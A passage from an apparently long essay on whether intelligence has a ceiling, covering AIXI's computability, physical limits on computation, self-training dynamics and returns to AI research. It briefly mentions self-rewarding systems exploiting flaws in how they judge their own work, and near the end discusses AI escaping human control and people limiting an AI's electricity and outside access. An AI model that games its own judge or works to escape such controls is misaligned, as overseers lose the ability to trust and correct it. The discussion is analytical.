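The guess can fall only finitely many times, so eventually it is correct. But nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might print the string, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Computer scientists call a quantity like this limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses eventually reach the right value and stay there.

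Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal agent should be at least limit-computable. An ordinary computer can't approximate anything harder to compute, even with unlimited time, so such an ideal would be useless as a guide to building machines. They then prove that AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, is not limit-computable.

Part of the difficulty is that when two actions are exactly equal in value, a program's estimates of those values may keep overtaking each other by smaller and smaller amounts, so its choice never settles. Either action would do, but it is hard to establish that they are equal. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by requiring only that the agent's expected reward always be within some small margin of the best.

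The original definition also counted only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives almost no reward and the world continues forever with no further reward. AIXI would take the second action, although the first gives more reward. Leike and Hutter count the rewards in every future, including those that end. This is a more sensible goal and makes the values easier to approximate.

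Together, the two changes give a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible. The margin can shrink towards zero as the agent goes on. In this precise sense, a machine with unlimited time could approach the ceiling.

Genewein and colleagues write that machines can approximate AIXI from below, and that some algorithms for doing so are certain to improve with more computing time. Their claim concerns AIXI's score, so it is compatible with Leike and Hutter's statement that AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation", which is about the exact choices of the original AIXI. An agent that breaks a tie differently from AIXI makes a different choice but gets the same score.

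Ordinary programs with scores very close to AIXI's must also exist. In their paper on universal priors, Leike and Hutter describe a program that stores AIXI's first k actions in a table, with an entry for each way events might go, and acts arbitrarily afterwards. If distant rewards count for little and k is large enough, the program scores almost as high as AIXI. But nobody could fill in the table without already knowing what AIXI would do, and the table would be enormous. Even if the environment could respond in only two ways at each step, a table covering 100 steps would need about 10³⁰ entries. So the existence of a near-perfect program is no reason to think that a human or machine could find it.

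### What brute force costs

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* explains how it works. AIXItl considers every program that is at most l bits long and takes at most time t to choose an action. Each program outputs a proposed action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a proof that they never overestimate the reward. It then takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

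AIXItl's computing time for each action is proportional to 2ˡ × t, so each extra bit of program length doubles it. When l is 100, there are about 10³⁰ programs to run, though 100 bits is barely enough to store the word "intelligence". Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, AIXItl could consider programs two bits longer each year, and would need 500,000 years to reach programs of about 125 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph.

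AIXItl's demand for computing power is the kind Genewein and colleagues have in mind when they say that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence. They also point out that brute-force search fails at almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress comes from searching more cleverly. Chess programs became much stronger than any person while searching only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Because AIXItl's method is particularly wasteful, its demands are weak evidence that intelligence itself must require so much computing power.

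*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Joel Veness and colleagues, shows how much a less ambitious version of AIXI can reduce the computation required. Their agent predicts what will happen next from patterns in its most recent experience, up to 96 bits in their tests, instead of considering every possible program. Before each action, it samples 500 possible futures rather than working out all of them, and looks between two and twelve steps ahead.

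They tested the agent on small problems without telling it the rules. It learned noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, a poker game with three cards, and a version of Pacman in which it couldn't see the whole maze or know exactly where the ghosts were. It did at least as well as two rival learning programs in every comparison. Its computing time grew only in proportion to how much it remembered and how far ahead it looked. But it needed less computing because it was less general. It could miss any pattern that depended on events further back than its memory reached, and more computing time alone wouldn't bring it to AIXI's level.

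### Agents that learn to act perfectly

The Legg-Hutter score is an average, so an agent can have a high score and still fail forever in some environments. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) looked for an agent that starts with no knowledge and eventually acts as well as possible in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected reward converges to the best possible. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes, but the share of time it spends on them must fall towards zero.

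They proved that no agent can meet the strong standard under any ordinary way of weighing present against future rewards. In one environment, an agent can press "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, or "down", which gives nothing. To meet the standard, the agent must eventually stop pressing "down" many times in a row. But in another environment, which looks the same to this agent, pressing "down" for long enough unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent will never find this reward, so it will always get half of what it could have.

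No ordinary program can meet even the weak standard. For any program, somebody could write an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program would choose. The program would never get a reward, although any other action would get the maximum every time.

An agent that isn't a program can meet the weak standard, at least if it discounts future rewards by a fixed percentage per step. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of all the environments and assumes it is in the first one that fits its experience. At step n, it also has a 1 in n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. The bursts become longer, so that the agent can find well-hidden rewards, and rarer, so that they take up a shrinking share of its time. No program can follow this method exactly, because no program can produce the list. But Jan Leike's thesis,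 *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a limit-computable agent that meets the weak standard.

An agent that is farsighted enough can't meet even the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that looks ahead in proportion to its age. To rule out a hidden reward, it might have to experiment for as long as it had already lived, and to do this repeatedly as it aged, so the time it lost would never become a negligible share of its life.

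Lattimore and Hutter don't think these results rule out artificial general intelligence, because the environment that defeats a program is about as complicated as the program, and the world generally isn't adversarial. They add that performance within a reasonable time usually matters more than performance in the limit. Both replies seem right, but Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge an exception to the first. If the environment includes another learning agent, both agents might have to keep getting more complicated indefinitely to stay ahead of each other.

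AIXI does not meet the weak standard either. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it stops exploring too soon in some environments. The agent with the best average therefore does not always learn to act well, and "the best possible agent" can mean different things.

It isn't clear that anyone should want an agent that meets the weak standard. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, unless it can secure the maximum reward, such an agent must repeatedly try every computable way of behaving, for stretches of any length. In a dangerous world, some of these experiments would be fatal. Oddly, the definition also counts an agent as optimal once it walks into a trap where it can never earn anything again, because no other agent could do better there.

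### Whose ceiling is it?

The length of a program depends on its language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. This hardly matters for measuring complexity, because any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that the effect of switching machines on AIXI is not limited in this way.

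Their example is a machine on which a very short program describes a kind of hell. Everything goes on as usual while the agent follows a particular routine, but if it ever departs from the routine, it gets no reward from then on. An AIXI that uses this machine gives the threat a high probability and keeps to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from it. It never learns that the threat is false, because it never departs from the routine to test it. If the routine predicts only every third digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s correctly, AIXI will do worse than a coin toss.

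Leike and Hutter show that a bad enough choice of machine can bring AIXI's score on the original scale arbitrarily close to the minimum. They can also construct a scale on which an agent that does nothing is almost perfectly intelligent. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

One reply is that such machines are perverse and a sensible scale would use a natural one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily machines imitate each other, and proved that his method gives no answer. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose that machine.

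Genewein and colleagues suggest the more practical remedy of training a predictor on as much data as possible from the sources people care about. The data would then largely determine which environments count as likely. This is sensible, but it gives up the hope of a scale independent of human interests. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments.

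The ceiling remains despite this objection, because each reference machine gives a scale with a highest score and an AIXI that attains it. But we can only ask how close a system is to the ceiling on a particular scale, since a system near the top of one scale may be near the bottom of another.

AIXI also isn't part of the world it reasons about. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate or at least approximate from below, and no computer can do either for AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, points out that AIXI therefore can't consider the possibility that its environment contains another AIXI. For the same reason, it has no accurate model of itself as a machine that somebody could damage, copy or improve. This is a serious gap in a theory of the endpoint of self-improvement, because a self-improving AI has to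 reason about itself and its successors.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the theory to agents that are part of their own environments and can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. Genewein and colleagues think this extension addresses the problem. But it also changes the ideal, since the best action for one such agent may depend on what the others do.

### A limit without a timetable

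A limit-computable agent that approaches AIXI's level might come close to it in a decade or in 10¹⁰⁰ years, and in general nobody can work out in advance how long it will need. The Legg-Hutter score doesn't penalise slowness, because the agent and the environment take turns and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. An agent that thought for a million years about each move could therefore have an excellent score and no practical use.

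Large language models offer singularitarians more encouraging evidence. A model learns to predict text, and a good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can leave out whatever it would have guessed. AIXI makes its own predictions by finding short programs that explain its experience. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that training a huge model on internet text is a limited approximation of AIXI's way of predicting, which improves as the model grows. They cite work showing that prediction could do most of what AIXI does. The rest would be planning, which developers could add by letting the model search through possible actions before choosing one.

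If this is right, today's approach to AI might reach far beyond the human level without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. Genewein and colleagues call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and mention that current models still struggle to keep learning after training, handle very long tasks and plan reliably. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains the best an engine can do but not how to build one. That comparison may be too generous to AIXI, because engineers can calculate an engine's maximum possible efficiency and compare their own engine with it, whereas nobody can calculate AIXI's score or any other agent's.

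### Where people stand

Nobody can compute the scores, so Hutter could only speculate about where people fall on the scale. If people are far below the top, machines could rise so far above them that the ascent would look like an explosion, even if it eventually stopped. If people are already close to the top, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so.

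Hutter thought people were probably far below the best possible agent. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and there is no good reason for the series to end with people. But he couldn't rule out that people were already nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals. He noted that behaviour that once looked irrational has sometimes turned out to make sense given people's actual goals.

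Legg and Hutter are even less certain in *Universal Intelligence*. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning programs might already score higher. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a practical test, which they noted is difficult because a computer can only approach the true score in the limit.

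Even an exact score might hide large differences in ability. Suppose a contest takes 1,000 bits to describe, the equivalent of about 125 letters of text. Its weight in the score is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so an agent that always won it would score less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ higher than one that always lost. Most of what people care about, from chess to running a company, takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe. Two agents could therefore have practically the same score even if one beat the other at everything that mattered to either.

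Hutter suggested that a tiny lead near the top might decide who survives, and this argument supports him better than his own comparison with a race. But not every tiny lead is decisive. Suppose one player chooses correctly 99.9% of the time and another 99.99% of the time. At noughts and crosses, which lasts at most nine moves, more than 99% of their games would have no mistakes and end in a draw. If they instead took turns in a contest that continued until someone made a mistake, the better player would win about ten times out of eleven.

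## Limits set by physics, computation and information

Unlike AIXI, which has unlimited time to compute each move, a real machine has a finite supply of energy and only the algorithms and data its designers have found. A shortage of any of these could keep it far below AIXI's level. Ord lists six possible ceilings, roughly from the most distant to the nearest.

| Ceiling | What it would stop | What might raise it |
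|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Every possible reasoner | Nothing |
| Energy and matter | An AI that already has the best hardware and algorithms | Spreading to other stars |
| Type of hardware | The improvement of silicon chips | A different kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The improvement of neural networks | A different approach to AI |
| Training data | Skills that the data don't cover | New data and experiments |
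| Flaws in the AI that began the process | One line of self-improving systems | Human help, or a different starting point |

The limit on intelligence is the only one that can't be moved. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. It would still need to do experiments, and it could lose a game that was unfair from the start. For example, a perfect chess player who starts without a queen and both rooks would lose to a grandmaster.

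The other ceilings can rise, though perhaps slowly. The sun is one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, so an AI that had used up the sun's energy could seek more from other stars. But even if it expanded at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time. If it took 1,000 years to reach a given number of stars, it would need another 1,000 years to reach eight times as many, and 2,000 more for the next eightfold increase.

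Lower in the table, Ord mentions that training data contain little about things that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly a surgeon should press. People could collect that information, just as they could replace silicon or neural networks. A self-improving system might also become too large and complicated to improve itself further, even though a better system was possible. Any of these obstacles could halt an intelligence explosion for years without permanently ending progress in AI.

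### How much computing physics allows

The physical limit closest to today's chips concerns heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer has to release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. The laws of motion don't let information vanish, so a bit that disappears from memory must end up somewhere else, usually in the random movement of molecules. The minimum is

kT ln 2

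where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short research note, compares Landauer's limit with real chips. It assumes that each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits. Eight are lost because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, and a couple more are lost in the steps in between. A chip at the limit could then do about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 did about 10¹³, so they could become about three million times as efficient, though current chipmaking methods may allow only a 200-fold improvement.

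Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output also knows the input. AND outputs 0 for three pairs of inputs, so someone who sees a 0 can't tell which pair went in. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible operations like NOT, if it keeps enough information to run the calculation backwards. A reversible computer could therefore be more than three million times as efficient as today's computers. It would still have to use energy to erase its mistakes.

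There is also a limit on speed. In the 1960s, Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Critics objected that he had misread Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a theorem that leads to a similar figure. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform no more than

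2E/πħ

operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre, and uses all the energy in its mass for computing. It could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among more processors would not raise the total, because each processor would have less energy and run more slowly.

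Memory has a limit too. According to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in one litre, this is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's more detailed estimate for his laptop is only about 2 × 10³¹. A black hole would reach Bekenstein's limit, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold only about five petabytes, and it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

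Nobody is likely to build the ultimate laptop. Lloyd notes that its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to remove the errors, roughly the power output of the sun. Lloyd therefore also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

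A 1,000-watt chip that does 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule does 10¹⁶ per second. Even if each of these counts as a thousand of Lloyd's simpler operations, his kilogram of ordinary matter would be 10²¹ times as fast. Getting data in and out would be a problem, since reading 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits per second takes more than 3,000 years. But the fundamental limits on speed and memory are far too distant to stop AI soon. Energy and the ability to make better chips will matter much earlier.

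### How much room is left

Forethought estimates how far each part of effective compute could rise before it reached a practical physical limit.

| Source of growth | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | about a trillionfold |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 3 millionfold |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | about 300,000-fold |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | a further billionfold |

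The figure for energy on Earth assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3%, and that solar power could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. After rounding each increase down to a power of ten, Forethought concludes that effective compute could grow about 10²³-fold on Earth, and 10³²-fold with all the sun's energy.

The software estimate matters most for an early intelligence explosion, since better software doesn't require new factories, but it is also the least certain. Forethought starts from a guess that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, it will be 100,000 times less efficient than a brain, so software could improve at least that much.

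Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that software could then become between ten thousand and ten billion times as efficient as the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing useful. The brain also has biological constraints that software doesn't, and it evolved by blind search. These are good reasons to think that the brain is not the best possible learner, but they don't show how much better a learner could be. Davidson and Houlden relied largely on asking people to guess, and even their wide range may be too narrow.

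The trillionfold figure also depends on how inefficient the first human-level AI is. If training it takes only 10²⁶ operations, software will have a thousand times less room to improve from that point, although the ceiling will be the same.

Such huge numbers may also make the possible gains in AI's capabilities seem larger than they are. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that moving from one generation of GPT models to the next, as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, has recently taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship continued, a trillionfold improvement in software would bring four more jumps of that size, and the 10²³-fold increase fewer than eight. Eight such jumps could still take AI far beyond people, since GPT-3 could barely write a working program.

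Exponential growth would use up even this much room quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow 10²³-fold in 23 years and use all the sun's energy nine years later. So the present growth rate can't continue for long, even if the ceilings are as high as Forethought thinks. An explosion would reach them sooner. These dates are not forecasts of when people will capture all the sun's energy.

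Software, chips and factories can stop improving at different times. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues call "bumpy", AI quickly makes software about a thousand times as efficient and then runs out of ways to improve it. Progress slows, and speeds up again only after AI has transformed chip design and then chip manufacturing. Someone who looked only at the slow years in between might conclude that AI had reached its final limit.

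### Proven limits and assumed limits

More computing power helps little with some problems. Suppose a puzzle has n switches and the only way to solve it is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. A chip that tries 10¹⁶ combinations a second can solve the puzzle with 78 switches in a year. The ultimate laptop is more than 10³⁴ times as fast, but it can handle only 193 switches in the same time. If most of the problems that matter to an AI are like this, its intelligence may level off long before its computing power does.

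Mathematicians have proved surprisingly little about what the best possible algorithms can do. Turing showed that no general method can solve the halting problem. Mathematicians have also proved that the time needed to play perfect chess grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. Other proven limits are no obstacle in practice. For example, sorting a million names by comparing them in pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons on average.

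Proven limits rule out a perfect general method but allow partial ones. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, points out that programmers can write a halting checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and keep improving it to give that answer less often. A self-improving AI only needs to understand the programs it might use, so Turing's theorem doesn't forbid self-improvement.

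Other limits are assumptions that came to be accepted because nobody could find a way around them. Until October 2026, one of the most useful was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which someone has to set n switches to satisfy a list of conditions like "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 20 is on". Algorithms had reduced the number of steps from 2ⁿ to about 1.3ⁿ. The hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the base past some number greater than 1, so the number of steps would always grow exponentially.

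AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Each company published an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. OpenAI also published a proof that a computer had checked line by line. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had found the core of the company's algorithm with no human input. Genewein and colleagues include both refutations among the feats that could cost a few dollars to match if computing keeps getting cheaper.

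Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, which was disproved at the same time. Those problems may still be hard, but computer scientists will need new reasons for thinking so. This weakens any argument that AI must level off because planning or design takes exponential time, unless the argument rests on a proven limit.

The refutation concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't mean that computers can now solve large 3-SAT puzzles quickly. An algorithm that takes 2^(100√n) steps is eventually faster than any exponential-time algorithm, but it is slower than trying all 2^n combinations until n reaches 10,000, when both take 2^(10,000) steps. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it beats other methods only on problems too large for anyone to solve.

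The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP. P consists of the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP consists of those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because an algorithm can quickly check a setting of the switches against each condition in turn. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis without showing that 3-SAT is in P, because 2^√n grows faster than every fixed power of n.

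If P equaled NP and the algorithms were fast in practice, a computer could quickly find any solution it could quickly check. A self-improving AI could then find any mathematical proof of manageable length, or the best program that passed a given set of quick tests. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, and that finding solutions will therefore remain harder than checking them. Even if they are right, the difference might be large only in unusual cases. For example, programs called SAT solvers routinely handle industrial problems with millions of true-or-false variables, because those problems have patterns that the programs can exploit.

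The disproof of the hypothesis is some evidence for Headroom. Human experts had looked for better algorithms for decades, and because they found none, many came to believe that none existed. This doesn't show that AI will break every such barrier, but people's failure to find a way past one is now a poor argument for a ceiling.

### Prediction and experiments

A better algorithm can't make up for measurements that nobody has taken. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere twice as accurately would extend the forecast by two days, and measuring it a million times as accurately would extend it by only 40 days. Ord thinks that predicting other agents may be just as difficult. If an opponent chooses between rock, paper and scissors by rolling a die, even AIXI can't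 expect to win more than one game in three.

An intelligent agent can often get around limits on prediction by making prediction less important. For example, engineers who build a high enough sea wall don't need to know when the next storm will come. So limits on prediction don't translate directly into limits on what an AI can achieve, although they do rule out a superintelligence that foresees everything.

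Experiments limit the speed of progress. An AI can choose better experiments, run many at once and simulate some of them, but a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts that AI could quickly leave human experts far behind if it automated all AI research, but questions whether a vast number of brilliant AI workers could then build science-fiction technologies within a couple of years. That would follow only if a shortage of talent were the main constraint on technology.

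Self-improvement involves physical delays. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about three months. New chip designs take many months to reach AI developers in large numbers, and a new chip factory takes years to build. An AI could shorten these delays, and Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute might one day double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. They point out that fruit flies, and therefore their small brains, can double in number in days. This is weak evidence about chip factories, as they partly concede, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. But it does show that no law of physics requires computing power to take years to double.

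### Can an AI learn from its own output?

Training data might run out before energy or chips do. A laboratory could let a model write its own training data, but it isn't obvious what the model would learn from text it could already write. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, appears to justify this doubt. It states that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about the world. If no surviving record contains evidence of how many people lived in a village in 1700, an AI can't find out by rewriting the records.

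But processing can make information usable. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet nobody knows most of those moves. Someone who works one out has learned something, although in the theorem's sense the rules already contained that information. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The theorem therefore limits what an AI can learn about facts outside its data, but has little to do with how well it can reason about the facts it has.

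The computer scientist Hector Zenil argues that language models face a stricter limit. He considers a model that trains repeatedly on its own output, with a share of outside data that shrinks towards zero. Each round uses a finite sample of text, which will leave out some rare ideas by chance. If an idea appears in one text in a thousand and the model trains on a thousand of its own texts, there is a 37% chance that none will contain it. Once the model has lost an idea, it is unlikely to produce it again. Errors also accumulate, because there is too little outside data to correct them. Zenil concludes that such a model must get worse, though he thinks that systems that search for explicit programs to explain their data might avoid this.

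This seems right about a model that only imitates itself. Small, isolated populations lose rare genes in the same way. But people who build self-improving models usually have them select their best answers and train only on those, which steers training toward better answers. It is unclear how far this can improve a model that does its own selecting.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, start from the observation that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Their training method works like this:

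1. The model writes several answers to each question and gives each a score.
2. It discards answers with low scores, and from the rest it picks the one it finds least uncertain, after allowing for length.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones it picked.

Let Uₛ be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and Uᵥ its average uncertainty about the answers it picks. Lower numbers are better. Sun and colleagues assume that the gap between them, G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, drives the improvement of both:

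dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is the amount of training, and α, β, k and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. If α is larger than β, ordinary answers improve faster than the picked ones, so the gap shrinks. When it reaches b/k, improvement stops. Both kinds of uncertainty approach their final levels in the same way as a cold drink approaches room temperature. If G₀ is the gap at the start, the uncertainty of ordinary answers falls by a total of

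α(G₀ − b/k)/(α − β)

If Uₛ starts at 1 and Uᵥ at 0.7, b is 0, and ordinary answers improve three times as fast as picked ones, both end up at 0.55. The model's ordinary answers are then better than its picked answers were at the start, because the picked answers improved too. Improvement stops there because picked answers are no longer better than ordinary ones.

Sun and colleagues tested this on several language models and sets of problems. In one experiment with Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini, the gap on two sets of mathematics problems shrank at a rate roughly proportional to its size, as the equations require. The picked answers remained better than the ordinary ones throughout training. The final results improved when a different model did a limited amount of the checking, and it mattered little whether this help came early or late.

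These experiments are good evidence that this kind of training levels off, but the ceiling is less certain. Sun and colleagues mostly measure a model's confidence in its answers, which can be high even when the answers are wrong. The ceiling also depends on α being larger than β. If checking improved as fast as answering, the gap would never close, and the equations would give no ceiling short of zero uncertainty. Nobody has shown that checking must always improve more slowly.

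A checker outside the model removes the problem in some fields. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a self-improving system can learn from, with formal checkers at the top and the model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. Across the papers they surveyed, systems with stronger checkers improved themselves more. Self-training works for mathematics and code, where a computer can test the results, and works less well where it can't. Systems that reward themselves often learn to exploit flaws in how they judge their work.

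Suppose a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and a proof checker accepts one. Learning which one gives the model about ten bits of information it didn't have before. In the strict sense of the data-processing inequality, this isn't new information about the world, since the validity of a proof follows from the axioms. But the model couldn't have worked it out reliably alone, and it can now train on a correct proof that perhaps no person has ever written.

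A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem is worth proving or that a new drug is safe. AI could therefore improve greatly through self-training in mathematics and programming but level off in politics or management, where results take years to appear and people disagree about which ones are good.

### Would a ceiling make AI safe?

Jeffrey Arle coined the term "Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis" for the idea that intelligence approaches a limit. For real machines, a weak version of it is almost certainly true. A computer with a finite memory can store only finitely many programs, so on any given measure at least one of them must be the best. The laws of physics also limit how many computers anyone can build and run.

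The same reasoning doesn't indicate how high the ceiling is. The ceiling would rule out an intelligence explosion only if it were close to the human level, which Chalmers and Hutter both thought unlikely. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while an AI can use a building full of chips. Limits on data and checking are the best reason to expect AI to stall near the human level in some fields, and these limits depend on current training methods.

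People who worry about AI can accept that intelligence has a distant limit, because they need to claim only that AI could become capable enough to escape human control. Chess programs, for example, beat every grandmaster even though they are far from perfect. The worry might hold even if the limit were not far above human intelligence. Millions of AI systems doing research, no more intelligent than the best people but faster and better coordinated, might be very hard to control.

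Still, the ceiling affects what would happen next. Ord complains that discussions of self-improvement sometimes treat the resulting AI as if it knew everything. Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that a superintelligence could certainly cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. An AI that has to do experiments, wait for factories and guess at the weather can make mistakes, and people might notice them in time. If people controlled its electricity, computers and access to the outside world, it might also start at a disadvantage, like the chess player without a queen and rooks. Nobody knows how much intelligence it would need to overcome those disadvantages, so proving that intelligence has a ceiling would not prove that people were safe from an AI below it.

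## Whether AI research pays back faster than it gets harder

How soon AI gets near any of these ceilings depends on two trends. Better AI adds to the labour available for AI research, but each improvement usually takes more labour to find than the one before. Progress speeds up if the labour grows faster than the difficulty, but if the difficulty grows faster, progress slows down even if AI does all the work.

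Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the question with an example. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI researchers become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two of them. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

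Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before it. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the important difference is whether each doubling of AI software's output takes more or less than twice as much work as the previous one. Researchers express this as the returns to research, r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An r above 1 means each doubling takes less than twice as much work. In the first case r is about 0.63, and in the second it is about 1.7.

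Even if r is below 1, software can improve a lot before progress becomes very slow. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Where the threshold comes from

Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), contains both sides of the contest. Dividing it by A gives the percentage growth rate:

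g = δL^λ A^(−β)

Here λ describes duplicated work and β describes rising difficulty. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 1.4, unless more researchers join.

When people do the research, employers can keep the growth rate steady only by hiring more researchers. Once AI does it, the number of researchers, L, rises in step with their efficiency, A, so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

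Economists can estimate r without waiting for AI to take over the research. Suppose that over some period A grew at a steady percentage rate while the number of researchers also grew at a steady rate. For g to stay constant, the effect of the extra researchers must have cancelled the effect of the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of L)

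If efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r is 1.5. This method doesn't require measuring λ and β separately. But it attributes the whole efficiency gain to the researchers, although they also had more and better chips each year.

### Harder ideas in other industries

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several industries with the number of researchers behind it. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In crop yields and medicine, too, a growing research effort produced only steady or slowing progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues take this as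 evidence that technology in these industries does not accelerate by itself, and that steady growth requires more and more research.

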